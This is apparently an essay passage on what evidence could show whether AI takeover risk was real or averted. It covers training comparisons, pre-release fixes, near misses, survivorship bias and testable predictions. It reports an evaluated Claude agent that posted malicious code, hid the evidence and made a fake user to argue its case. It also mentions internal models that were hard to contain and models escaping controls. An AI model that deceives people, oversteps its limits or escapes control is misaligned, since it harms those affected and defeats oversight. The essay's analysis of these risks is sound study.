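The Y2K analogy therefore gives neither side much support. It is more useful for deciding what to investigate, because the best evidence about Y2K came from clock tests, poorly prepared countries and records of faults, rather than from the quiet New Year.

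### Evidence that doesn't require a disaster

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a reason not to wait for the outcome. They compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The uncertainty came from imprecise measurements, and better ones resolved it within months. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the risk from misalignment is zero. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures, the group behind AI 2027, objects to giving "speculative" risks a lower priority. But both positions are compatible with research that could settle the question sooner.

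#### Training models with and without a safety method

The closest thing to a Y2K clock test is to compare models trained with and without a safety method. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) did this with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training models on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training them on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic thinks Claude should act and why.

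This is good evidence that training can change a model's behaviour in situations very different from its training examples. But the dilemmas were fictional, the models weren't the most capable ones, and the experiment can't show whether a model that misbehaved in the test would have caused serious harm outside it. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". If that remains true of much stronger models, this training will deserve less of the credit for an uneventful transition, and other safety measures, luck or a smaller danger than feared will deserve more.

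To test the sceptics' view, researchers would also have to put both models under ordinary controls, such as limited permissions and human monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that models can be deceptive. They would be wrong about control if the model without safety training regularly got past well-run controls.

#### Problems corrected before release

Developers' records of model misbehaviour they corrected before release could show that a danger existed and that someone acted on it. But a correction can also hide a problem. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. These records are therefore much more convincing if independent auditors retested the model with cases the developer hadn't used.

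Some of the most important evidence may concern models that companies never release. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

Both sides could claim support from a decision to withhold such models. The worried side could say that companies took a danger seriously, as it wants them to, while Narayanan and Kapoor could say that organisations refused to deploy systems they couldn't trust, as they predict. But a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research. AI Futures argues that slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection in that case, because AI companies face little regulation and quickly start using their own latest models.

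#### Developers who took less care

If careless developers had as few serious incidents as careful ones with equally capable models, safety work probably achieved little. AI Futures describes one case of carelessness, in which an untested update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, then restored it, and people kept using it. The episode is evidence against the idea that companies always test their systems carefully before release. It provides little evidence about takeover, because Grok was not capable of one.

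Comparing careful developers with careless ones can also mislead. Careless developers can copy methods that others paid to develop, as late starters did with Y2K, and careful ones may record more incidents because they look harder for them. Such comparisons work only for smaller incidents, since a takeover caused by one developer's model would affect everyone and leave no unharmed group to compare.

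#### Near misses

Christiano described an incident from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of a Claude agent, a version of the model that can act on its own. According to Field, the agent posted malicious code on a public software site to complete a challenge. It then hid the evidence from the software's maintainer and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable.

This shows that a model can deceive people to complete a task. Whether it was a near miss for something much worse, and how it bears on the wider dispute, depend on what limited the damage. If ordinary controls would easily have contained a more capable model too, the incident supports the sceptics. If only a safeguard introduced because of warnings would have contained it, the incident supports safety work. If nothing would have, the incident suggests that the model's limits have protected the world so far.

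Security failures can be near misses too. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports Christiano as saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. If the intruders did little damage, that may have been because of who they were rather than because the defences were good.

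### How two indicators could change the answer

Suppose the transition has been uneventful, and investigators then check two indicators. The first is whether advanced models without safety training get past ordinary controls far more often than models with it (a "large gap"). The second is whether there was a serious near miss, meaning that an AI system escaped its developer's control and no safeguard stopped it. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the last two rows assume an uneventful transition.

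| | Danger small | Danger real, safety work effective | Danger real, safety work ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of an uneventful transition | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of finding a large gap | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of finding a serious near miss | 10% | 20% | 70% |

The last column attributes an uneventful transition to luck. An uneventful transition favours the small-danger explanation over effective safety work by only 1.1 to 1, and over luck by 2 to 1. A large gap favours effective safety work over a small danger by 8 to 1, and a serious near miss favours luck over a small danger by 7 to 1.

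To combine the evidence, we multiply down each column, using the chance of not finding something where investigators didn't find it. If they find a large gap but no near miss, the starting values of 50, 25 and 25 become 4.5, 14.4 and 0.75. We then divide each by their total to get the probabilities in the third row below.

| Evidence | Danger small | Safety work effective | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
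| Uneventful transition only | 59% | 26% | 15% |
| No large gap, no near miss | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Large gap, no near miss | 23% | 73% | 4% |
| No large gap, near miss | 36% | 7% | 56% |
| Large gap, near miss | 9% | 62% | 30% |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

The uneventful transition raises the probability that the danger was small from 50% to 59%. Depending on the two indicators, the final probability is between 9% and 86%. The calculation assumes that the indicators are independent given each explanation.

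The answer also depends heavily on what each side expects the tests to show. If a sceptic had given a large gap a 40% chance instead of 10%, finding one without a near miss would leave the probability of a small danger at 54%, not 23%. Either side could explain away almost any result if it chose its expectations after seeing the tests.

### What survivors can't see

People who investigate plane crashes can count both the planes that crashed and those that landed. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, people can only investigate worlds where none happened. Their records will contain no such catastrophes whether the risk was tiny or enormous, so they can infer little from those records about how large the risk was.

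Near misses help investigators estimate the danger, but survivors also see too few of them. If many worlds each faced an average of four dangerous incidents, occurring at random, and each incident had a 50% chance of destroying the world, only about 14% of the worlds would survive. Their records would show an average of two incidents each, half the true rate, so investigators who relied on those records would underestimate the danger.

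This problem is less severe for a takeover that leaves people alive, which Christiano thinks is possible. Those people would know the warning had been right, even if they could no longer do anything about it.

### Statements each side could make now

Narayanan and Kapoor have made predictions that could count against them. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites an assessment that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI itself. That is some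 evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor by their own standard, though human researchers are still involved, so it is well short of full self-improvement.

The sceptics would not accept that rapid progress alone refutes them, because they think obstacles outside AI systems will keep its effects gradual. A prediction about control would therefore better test their view on safety. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, says that none of their arguments is conclusive and that this should weigh heavily in collective decisions. A sceptic can accept that and still make a firm prediction about what ordinary controls will achieve.

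People worried about takeover should also say what would change their minds. Christiano said recent events were roughly what he would expect "shortly before something really bad were to happen". He could publish a list of the signs he would expect beforehand, and of what he would expect to see over the next year if he were wrong.

The following examples are statements that each side could make, with thresholds that both would have to agree on beforehand.

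| Statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Sceptic: "Through 2028, ordinary controls will contain advanced models that have had no alignment training." | In independent tests, such models escape in more than 5% of attempts while people are defending the system. |
| Sceptic: "Through 2028, AI won't clearly beat trained teams at geopolitical forecasting." | An AI system has a clearly better Brier score than the best team across several hundred questions. |
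| Worried person: "By the end of 2028, advanced models without alignment training will often try to resist human control." | Fewer than 1% try, in realistic tests that the models show no sign of recognising. |
| Worried person: "This set of safety measures would cut the risk of takeover from 50% to 10%." | Models trained without those measures do no worse in independent tests than models trained with them. |

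None of these results would settle the dispute alone. A model might resist control but be too weak to succeed, or hide its intentions in every test. Anyone who expects to attribute an uneventful transition to luck should also say now what kind of near miss would support that claim. Companies could help by preserving their incident reports and internal test results, including those for models they never release, and agreeing now to open them to an independent inquiry later.
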